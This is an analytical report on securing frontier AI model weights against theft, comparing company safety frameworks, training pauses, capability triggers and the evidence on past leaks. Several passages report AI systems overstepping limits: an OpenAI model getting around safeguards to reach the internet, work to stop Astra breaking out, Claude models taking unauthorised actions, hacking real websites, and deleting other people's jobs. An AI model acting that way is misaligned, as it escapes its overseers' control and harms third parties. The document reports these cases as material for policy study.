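| Helps experts make novel ones | Roughly SL4 | No separate level | Halt until standards exist |
| Gives major help with cyberattacks | No entry | SL2+ | High controls; halt at Critical |
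| Speeds up AI research | Roughly SL4 if progress doubles | SL3 | High controls |
| Fully automates AI research | Roughly SL4 | SL4 | Halt until standards exist |
| When the security duty starts | No stated date | During development | During development |
| When misuse safeguards are due | No stated date | Before external deployment | Before external deployment |

The rows are approximate because the companies' thresholds don't match exactly, but the companies also disagree on substance. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for novel biological weapons, while Google DeepMind has no higher level for them than for weapons in general. As a result, one of two equally dangerous models might be much better protected against theft than the other.

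Google DeepMind can also go ahead without the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching the security that others apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomed SL2+ but noted that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

### When the model arrives before the security

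The main objection to this position is that a framework can require security that the developer doesn't have. The finished model is then exposed until someone builds that security. Anthropic's fourth row, for example, recommends roughly SL4, while the company's own plan offers research towards better security. People who want precautions at the end of training can point out that a developer can delete spare copies or move the files to an isolated network much sooner.

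Those are security measures too, so this position doesn't rule them out. But its defenders mainly reply that security can rise in steps as models become more capable. Thieves can do little harm with a weak model, so a developer can start with modest protection and have each further step ready before a model needs it. Google DeepMind's levels work this way. It sets "alert thresholds" a little below each critical level, meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. OpenAI reports that it took such a step in June 2025, adding security controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

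OpenAI faced a harder case in August 2026. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not yet done so on 7 August, when it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical abilities in cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also set stricter security requirements for work on Astra, let the work that met them continue and left many other tasks paused. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached Critical.

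The episode shows that a company can raise its security during development, though OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI was mostly trying to keep Astra from breaking out, so it isolated the code the model wrote and cut off routes to the internet. Some of its changes, such as giving fewer accounts permanent privileges, should also hinder a thief. But OpenAI didn't mention theft of the weights, and a barrier that contains a model won't necessarily keep out an intruder who has an employee's password.

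Raising security in steps also depends on knowing when a model is approaching the next threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin for this, but the company dropped it a year later because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. A model could therefore test below a threshold when training ends and turn out to be above it a year later. The developer could then improve its security, but that would not protect a copy that had already been stolen.

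The reply also doesn't settle what to do with a model that needs more security than it has. OpenAI's rule is to halt development, but the existing checkpoints could still be stolen. Google DeepMind can decide that its security is adequate because it matches its competitors', which would let security fall short across the whole industry. Anthropic's 2024 policy did cover such a model, with an isolated network and deletion as a last resort, but the company has since replaced that policy.

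A developer can avoid the risk of weight theft by not training the next model until its security is ready. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run works partly like this. As Johnson reported, Amodei said the company could extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January. But a developer has to make this choice before training starts, long before any release.

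## The case for deciding before training starts

A developer that waits until training ends to decide whether it can safely hold a model may be too late. Training produces checkpoints worth stealing before it ends, strong security takes longer to build than a model takes to train, and a company that has paid for a model will be reluctant to lock it away. On this view, the developer should decide before pretraining, based on the model it expects to get. Anthropic's 2023 policy worked this way, and METR recommended something similar.

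### Why the end of training may be too late

A thief who copies a checkpoint 90% of the way through pretraining gets most of what the developer paid for. Finishing the training would take roughly the remaining 10% of the computing power, plus suitable data and some skill. Early checkpoints of a dangerous model may well be harmless, but a check at the end of training does nothing to protect late ones.

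Pretraining takes weeks or months, but the strongest protections take years to build. A developer that discovers at the end of training that its model needs SL4 can put the weights on an isolated network, but it can't build SL4 in time to use the model normally. If it had considered this before training, it could have started on the security first or trained a smaller model.

The company's incentives also change once it has spent the money. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion, cost $300 million to train, and carry a theft risk that the company values at $800 million. Before training, the company stands to gain $700 million, which is less than the risk, so it shouldn't start. After training, the $300 million is gone, so the company compares $1 billion with $800 million and uses the model. Both decisions are sound given the money at stake when each is made, and a dislike of wasting the $300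 million would give the company another reason to use the model.

Waiting before training has downsides too. Rivals keep working, and the developer has to use expensive chips for something less valuable in the meantime. But it can still start a delayed run later, whereas it can't recover stolen weights.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The main real example is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company's security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) were not yet good enough for it to train the next generation of models. The company wanted the time primarily to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about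 one, had prompted the delay. By contrast, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's delay in September came after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission.

Delaying pretraining was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from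 all)" of the lost time.

The condition for resuming is loose, because Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, and the company alone decides how much progress is enough and whether it has made it. Anthropic was slightly stricter earlier in the year, when it partially paused training after Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each team reassigned to security work had to meet exit criteria before returning to its old job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. The November delay doesn't meet that standard, since outsiders can't predict when it will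 end.

#### Whether the pause is only nominal

Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter named Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to post-training, as it would have anyway. One reply was that a fake pause announced this publicly would provoke a whistleblower. Another was that Anthropic wouldn't sacrifice trust for so small a gain. Both are reasonable guesses about incentives, but neither is evidence of how the company is using its chips. The staff transfers are better evidence, because they take people away from making models more capable.

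Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a way to check how much of a company's computing power goes to research and development on capabilities. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor verified them. In their example, the share is 64%. If Anthropic moved its idle pretraining chips to post-training, its share would hardly fall, and outsiders could see that the pause was mostly a change of schedule.

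For weight theft, though, even a convenient gap in the schedule helps if the company uses it to improve security, because the next model's weights don't exist yet. Existing models are still a worry, since six weeks of extra post-training could make one of them considerably more dangerous while it is still under the old security.

#### A delay of two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week delay on AI progress. Lifland reported that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group considered a slight underestimate. The number seems to be so small because the group was considering a delay to one pretraining run while research and development continued. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found a similar effect for waiting periods after training,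 using the group's takeoff model, which simulates AI speeding up AI research. During the wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Cutting capabilities research itself has a much larger effect in this kind of modelling. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that limiting it to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

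But the estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and Anthropic also needs time to prepare to guard them. If the next pretraining run produces the dangerous model, the delay will have given Anthropic six more weeks to prepare, even if it barely changes when the world gets such models. Most of that benefit disappears if the capabilities come from improving an existing model instead.

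What thieves could take also depends on whether research slows or only training runs do. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, argued that slower American development would leave Chinese companies with worse models and algorithms to steal, and less capable models to distil. That holds if research slows, but if only training runs slow, researchers keep finding better methods that nobody has yet used at full scale. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warned that others could steal this unused progress and speed up their own work. A company that delays a run to secure its weights should therefore protect its methods as well.

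### Knowing about the danger in time

Deciding before training is very difficult because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. To apply such a law before training, someone has to predict which thresholds the model will reach. Lifland supported giving the government power to block training but thought contested judgment calls would be hard to avoid, given the current science of risk assessment.

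A company deciding for itself has the same problem. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) doubted that companies tend to act on ambiguous evidence. He was discussing promises to pause if rivals pause, but a forecast that a model might turn out dangerous is also ambiguous, and acting on it would go against the company's commercial interest.

A developer could use the computing power it plans to spend, a forecast from other models, or tests of the model itself.

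| Trigger | Earliest warning | Main thing it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Better methods, post-training and tools | Many, if the threshold is low enough to be cautious |
| Forecast from earlier or smaller models | Before the run | Sudden changes in the trend; specific dangerous skills | Unknown, and hard to measure |
| Tests of checkpoints or the finished model | During or after the run | Abilities that testers fail to bring out, or that developers add later | Probably fewest, but more if doubt counts as danger |

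#### Training compute

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows before a run starts roughly how many calculations it will take. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For a typical language model, a developer can estimate the total by multiplying the number of weights active at each step by the number of tokens in the training data, then multiplying the result by six.

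The weakness of a compute threshold is that better methods get more ability from the same compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with 37 billion active weights on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on V3's base model had raised the score on a hard mathematics exam from about 16% to over 70%. A threshold too high to cover V3 would also have missed the much more capable model made from it. Counting the compute spent on post-training helps only a little, because post-training can add a lot of ability for a small share of the total compute.

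A compute threshold can also produce many false alarms. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and developers had added special protections against weapon-making to only a few of them. If the rest posed no weapons risk, most of the alarms would have been false. The EU didn't design its threshold to identify models that help make weapons, so this is no criticism of the law. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more dangerous models that were trained efficiently.

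#### Forecasts from other models

Developers can forecast better by training small models first and extending the trend. The usual measure is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But that forecast covered one training recipe, and someone who wants to build a weapon cares about a model's abilities rather than its loss. OpenAI noted that some specific abilities remained hard to predict.

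Forecasts based on previous generations of models are less reliable, because training methods change between generations. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss over several years, and METR calculated from it that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to compute and data, would suggest a slowdown. Anyone who had planned their security around the older trend would have expected the past year's progress to take several years.

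Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has nevertheless proposed limits based partly on this measure. Developers would agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. A developer could forecast a model's perplexity before a run, track it during training, and stop before it crossed the limit.

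Larsen and colleagues discussed four weaknesses that Pachocki admitted. Different companies' figures are hard to compare, the measure isn't tied to tests that would help a developer decide what to do, it doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. They thought an independent body could fairly easily make the figures comparable by using a shared set of test data. The failure to capture advances outside pretraining is the most serious weakness. They considered it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and no limit on pretraining would give warning of that.

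A company could also cheat by making a capable model score badly on perplexity. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues expected auditors to catch a trick this crude, but perhaps not subtler ones. They still supported the proposal as one part of a slowdown.

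It is hard, even in principle, to find out how often forecasts raise false alarms. If a developer forecasts danger and cancels the run, there is no finished model to check the forecast against. The developer would learn more by finishing the run under stronger security and comparing the forecast with the test results, but it can only do that if it has the security.

#### Tests during and after training

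Testing a checkpoint gives direct evidence about the model. It can also give useful warning, as it did with Astra, which OpenAI flagged as possibly Critical more than three weeks before it published its confirmation. But one correct warning is little evidence of how often such tests are wrong.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed an industry-wide scheme based on such tests. If a model failed a set of evaluations, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would be notified and pause related work. They would resume only after analysing the dangerous capabilities and meeting safety thresholds. The scheme's weakness against theft is that the failed model's weights already exist by the time anyone pauses.

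Tests also miss abilities that nobody has brought out yet. A checkpoint from pretraining may be poor at following instructions, so testers have to do some post-training to see what it could become. Even a finished model can gain a lot from tools such as web search and the ability to run code. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, of about 25% without tools and about 39% with them. Both scores came from the same family of model, and someone who stole the weights could add tools too.

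A developer can allow for this by setting the alarm threshold some way below the dangerous level. A larger margin misses fewer dangerous models but stops more harmless ones. Nobody knows the right size, which is why Anthropic dropped its fixed margin. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 without proof of danger were also accepting some false alarms. How many they got depends on how much the models could have helped a novice, which we can't infer from the decision to add safeguards.

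### When training ends

"End of training" is a vague trigger. Developers can produce several models from one base model, and refining and testing them has no fixed end. A company that wanted to put off a check could say it was still refining the model, even while its staff used a checkpoint every day.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is vague in the same way, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and somebody has to decide which updates do. Lifland estimated the effects of a 60-to-90-day version on the generous assumption that it would apply to every incremental improvement. A company could avoid much of the wait by applying it only to models with a new name.

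Irving pointed out that a company pausing alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and existing work, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. A company could define the end of training the same way. A law would need events that an inspector can date, such as the end of the pretraining run or the first use of a checkpoint for anything besides testing. After that, the developer could repeat the tests at fixed intervals and whenever it had added a certain amount of post-training, so it couldn't avoid them by never declaring the model finished.

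### What an earlier check leaves to do

A company would probably do best to use compute and forecasts before the run to decide how much security to prepare, while treating both as rough guides. A false alarm at that stage leaves the company with better security than its next model needs. That is expensive, but the company will probably want the security for a later model anyway. Cancelling a run because of a false alarm costs much more, so it should take stronger evidence to cancel.

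At the end of training, the developer then only has to check whether the forecast was wrong. If the model is more capable than expected, the developer should immediately cut the number of copies and restrict access, and delay wider internal use until security is strong enough. If the model is less capable, the developer can relax some of the precautions. Either way, comparing the result with the forecast should improve the next forecast.

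A check before training doesn't replace the one at the end, because post-training can make the earlier forecast wrong. But a developer that waits until the end to ask whether it can protect the model will have only emergency measures left if it can't. Amodei still considers pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A company that shares this view can't delay a training run indefinitely, and may have to start before its security is ready.

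## The case that theft adds too little risk, or restraint costs too much

People who doubt that these precautions are worthwhile have two objections. Some think a stolen model gives the thief little that they couldn't soon get in another way. Others think a careful developer that holds back will let careless ones take the lead. The first objection depends on what thieves want and how quickly comparable models appear elsewhere, and the second depends on how competitors behave, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

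### What a thief would gain

Several of the obvious motives for stealing a model are weak. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he described as hastily written, Dave Banerjee said he thought selling public access to a stolen model wouldn't pay, because a state like Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. Even if the stolen model was better than anything on the market, he expected its developer to release it and undercut the thief.

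A thief would also learn little from the files about how to build the next model. They would show the architecture but not the training methods, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents and it disclosed trade secrets when asked. (Banerjee added that anyone who can take the weights has probably taken many of the methods too.) Another government might pay $100 million or more for the files, but he doubted they were worth much if freely downloadable models were only a couple of months behind.

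These points support the view that theft changes little, but Banerjee didn't apply that view to every model. A thief could remove the safety training and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. He also saw "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In his example, OpenAI has a model that makes its AI research five times as fast, and a lagging country steals it to get the same boost.

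A trigger at the end of training would apply to this kind of model. Once a model is on sale, people who want ordinary help from it can pay for it, and once someone publishes an equally good one, anyone can download that. Before then, theft may be an outsider's only way to get the model. Banerjee's reasons for indifference therefore mostly concern models that are already available, while the research boost he worried about comes from models that outsiders can't yet get legitimately.

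Anthropic has played down theft for a different reason. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company decided in May 2025 that theft was generally not the main danger from models at its lower threshold for AI research, which was the ability to do a junior researcher's work. It was more worried that such a model would sabotage the company from inside. But a thief could use a stolen model to speed up research even if the model never misbehaved. Anthropic's current recommendations for models that automate AI research do cover theft.

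### Preventing spread or preparing for it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument about how society should protect itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they oppose relying on nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on publishing weights. They think these policies can't hold for long, because many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that a society that relies on nonproliferation will be badly prepared when it fails, for instance because someone leaks a model's weights.

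Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical of precaution as a general approach to AI, because the risks are so hard to identify before deployment. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. This includes early warning systems, better defences against known risks and more technical expertise in government. They counted the theft of a proprietary model's weights among the shocks to prepare for, along with the release of an open-weight model.

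An attacker who uses a model to help make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recommended better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, so they should also work if the AI was stolen.

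For cyberattacks, they pointed to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at this for years, and anyone can download them. These tools became central to defence because defenders had them too, and had better access to the systems they were testing.

That comparison doesn't fit the theft of an unreleased model. Attackers and defenders could both download fuzzers, but a thief would have the model while the hospitals and power companies it might be used against are still waiting for it. If nobody has noticed the theft, those organizations won't know they should hurry.

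The best evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's position is how quickly others catch up. They estimate that publicly available models trail the leading ones by "at most a few months". If so, a stolen copy adds to the danger for only about that long. This period is the replication lag, the time until others could get a comparable model without stealing it. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and someone else publishes the weights of an equally good one in July. A thief who copies the files in January has a six-month head start, but one who copies them in June has only a month. The lag may be longer for a thief who wants a model without safeguards, since some publicly available models are services with filters.

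Six months is still useful to defenders, because resilience takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the American government's record has been underwhelming. They also accepted that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. So even if they are right about the lag, theft still takes away time needed for resilience. That loss matters only if someone would have used the time. If the hospitals wouldn't have fixed anything by July, the theft only makes the attacks happen sooner.

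Their argument is also weaker against a company's own precautions than against government controls. They objected in particular to extraordinary government interventions, which have some or all of three features: they restrict an activity because of harm that hasn't happened yet, they burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal process of government. A company that guards its own files is acting before any harm, but it isn't burdening anyone else or bypassing a legislature. A law that made every developer lock up its new models would raise more of their concerns.

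A developer can secure the weights and still offer the model to customers. Securing them therefore does fairly well on Narayanan and Kapoor's own 2025 test for policies, which was that a policy should still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. They would worry that companies and governments might treat good security as a substitute for all other measures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected highly capable models to remain widely available and wanted resilience to become central to managing the risks, but they also wrote that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time".

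### When careful developers hold back

The objection about competitors could be right even if theft is very dangerous. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment in February 2026, it described a collective-action problem in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one pauses alone. It said this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

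Anthropic also had practical reasons for the change. In its February announcement, it said it had been able to put its ASL-3 protections in place on its own at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. For example, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also hoped to persuade others to act when models crossed its danger thresholds, but its biology tests were ambiguous. It could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but it couldn't argue strongly that they were high either.

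Earlier versions of the policy had also allowed for careless competitors. Williams and Freund traced the history of this escape clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky (2026), who had led the work on the new version, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself more firmly than it was.

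Williams and Freund also pointed out that Anthropic used to start with strong future protections, which it could weaken if competitors were lax. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. In the specific commitments below, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

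| What Anthropic has to know | What it will then do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if needed | One careless competitor is enough to cancel it |
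| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Does not necessarily involve a delay |

Anthropic's commitment to delay depends on its having a significant lead. If a rival stole the highly capable model, Anthropic might lose that lead, and its obligation to delay would lapse just when the danger had increased. The commitment to copy better safeguards is more useful, because it isn't limited to highly capable models. If a competitor found a cheap way to protect weights much better, Anthropic would have to try to do the same.

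Anthropic can also justify going ahead by arguing that its own models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. But every company can use this reasoning. If ten companies each contribute a tenth of a large risk, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave nine-tenths of it. To discourage abuse, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must also describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

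Williams and Freund agreed that the collective-action problem is real, but thought Anthropic had lost something by dropping its commitment to pause. A pause would have credibly shown that the company took the risks seriously, and could have spurred others to solve the problem. They also worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't have kept.

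Another question is whether Anthropic needs to be in front. Amodei argued that a leading company has more power to pull others towards responsible practices. He wrote that when job candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. But he conceded that this works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's race for the lead makes others race too, which isn't worth it if Anthropic's own safety practices are still inadequate.

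There is little evidence so far about how badly restraint backfires. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and he considered the overall strategy a success. If he is right, a company can survive some restraint. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a larger act of restraint. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It is too early to say whether competitors will do the same or take Anthropic's customers.

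### Holding one model or stopping the programme

Anthropic's argument is mainly about a developer that stops developing. Locking down one finished model is a much smaller sacrifice, because staff can keep working with the previous model and customers can keep paying for it. If the lockdown lasts a month, the developer loses a month of whatever advantage the new model would have given it. That could matter in a close race, but it would hardly let the least careful companies set the pace.

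This reply works only if the lockdown is short. If a model needs security that will take three years to build, waiting for that security effectively means giving up the model, and probably its successors, so the collective-action argument applies in full.

A model whose only copy is on a disconnected drive also can't do much good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. By contrast, he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

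But safety research needs far fewer copies than a public service does. A small team could study the model on an isolated network, or use it there to look for software flaws. The objection is therefore strong against deletion and offline storage, but weak against limits on copies and access. It is more serious for defenders outside the company, such as a hospital's security team, who can't use the model themselves. The developer can send them its findings, but its staff may not know which of the hospital's systems to examine.

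Theft also threatens the lead that the developer is trying to keep. Banerjee gives the example of a model that makes research five times as fast. If a rival 10 months behind stole that model and had enough chips to use it fully, the rival would reach the developer's current position in two months instead of 10. A developer that thinks the world is safer with it in the lead should therefore be willing to spend a good deal on security, and to hold back a new model for a few weeks if that would make theft much less likely.

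This is a strong reply to the collective-action argument, but it doesn't answer the claim that theft adds little risk, since someone who expects comparable models to appear everywhere within months already thinks the lead is short. It does make the two objections awkward to hold together, because if a few months' lead is worth racing for, it is presumably also worth stealing. Someone could still hold both by saying that the lead matters because it gives a company influence over competitors and governments, which a thief can't copy. That answer fits Amodei's point about recruitment but not his other reason for not stopping. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and theft could help them do that.

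Competition won't make companies guard against every thief. A group that wants a model to help it build a weapon doesn't take the developer's customers or threaten its lead. Strong security against rival states should also stop most such groups, but a company that cares only about its lead might neglect an old checkpoint that no rival wants, even though it could still help someone build a weapon.

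Pausing releases makes security more important. If Anthropic finishes a new model but doesn't release it, the files still exist, and by Banerjee's reasoning thieves may want them more because outsiders can't get the model any other way. The model also stays worth stealing for as long as it is unreleased, unless someone else publishes one as good.

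## How likely it is that trained weights are stolen

Nobody can calculate the chance of theft from past cases, because none has been confirmed. Bengio and colleagues knew of none up to December 2025, and none seems to have come to light in 2026. The evidence has to come from other kinds of loss, expert judgement about what attackers can do, and what AI companies and their critics say about security. That evidence is enough to show which thieves are the bigger worry, but not to quantify the risk.

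### What people have taken so far

| Case | Who took it | What they took | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Someone with access to the files | Weights | Posted online |
| A Mistral model, 2024 | An employee of a customer | Weights, in compressed form | Posted online |
| Google, 2022–23 | An engineer | Trade secrets about chips and data centres | Company investigation |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An outside hacker | Staff discussions of the company's technology | Press report a year later |
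| Anthropic, 2026 | Contractors at outside vendors | Use of several models, without the weights | Outside tip |

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later the files were circulating on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks provide little evidence about how hard it is to break into a developer's systems. They do confirm that nobody can retrieve the files once they have spread.

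In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working at Google, Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for about a year, starting in May 2022. Google discovered this only at the end of 2023. He took information about how to build and run the machines, not a model.

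A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to the New York Times. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public didn't learn of the breach until the newspaper reported it in July 2024.

The 2026 incident involved a much more capable model. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's disclosures by the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*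 reports that the company learned about it from an outside tip. Nobody took the weights, so the contractors could no longer use the model once Anthropic cut off their access.

### What the absence of known thefts shows

A theft might never become public, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose five leading developers have each had a model worth stealing for three years, which makes 15 developer-years. The table gives the chance of seeing no confirmed theft in that time, for different illustrative guesses about how often thefts happen and how often they become public.

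| Thefts per developer per year | If 10% become public | If 50% become public | If all become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 47% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

If most thefts become public, the absence of any known theft rules out a high rate. But if only one in ten does, there would be nearly a 50% chance of no known thefts even if each developer lost a model every two years.

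Whether a theft becomes known depends on the thief. People who leak a model to make a point or to share it reveal the leak by posting the files, which is how the leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model became known. A gang demanding a ransom has to tell at least the victim. An intelligence service has strong reasons to keep a theft secret, and can run the model unseen on its own machines. The absence of known thefts is therefore decent evidence against theft by leakers and extortionists, but very poor evidence against theft by spies.

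The risk of theft also depends on whether the company notices an intrusion. State hackers who tampered with SolarWinds' widely used network software in 2020 had access to American government departments for most of that year before a security firm found them. There are signs that AI companies miss incidents too. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi blog, 2026) that Anthropic had run a test in which its AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and had hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

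ai.rud.is describes another case, in which AI agents were working unmonitored on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed them because one deleted a large number of other people's jobs, which is the kind of conspicuous act a thief would try to avoid.

These were failures to monitor AI systems, and Anthropic may watch the storage around its weights more closely. The weights are also very large. Terabytes leaving a network should be easier to spot than a few hundred documents, and Anthropic says its controls include limits on outgoing data. A theft of weights is probably more likely to be noticed than a theft of trade secrets, though the company might still not disclose it.

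The law doesn't always require a company to report a theft. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. In a June proposal for stricter rules, Anthropic (2026) listed any "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" as a critical safety incident. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to report such a theft to the EU's AI Office within days. But these reports go to regulators, not necessarily to the public, and companies can report only the thefts they notice.

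### What RAND's ratings are based on

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack, ranging from stolen passwords to physical break-ins, compromised suppliers and the bribery of staff. It drew them from published research, known incidents and its 32 expert interviews. Many have worked against other companies and governments, so the list is good evidence that the routes exist. People often cite it as evidence that theft is likely. RAND did estimate how feasible each attack would be for each of its five classes of attacker, but those ratings are expert judgement, not success rates measured by trying the attacks on AI companies.

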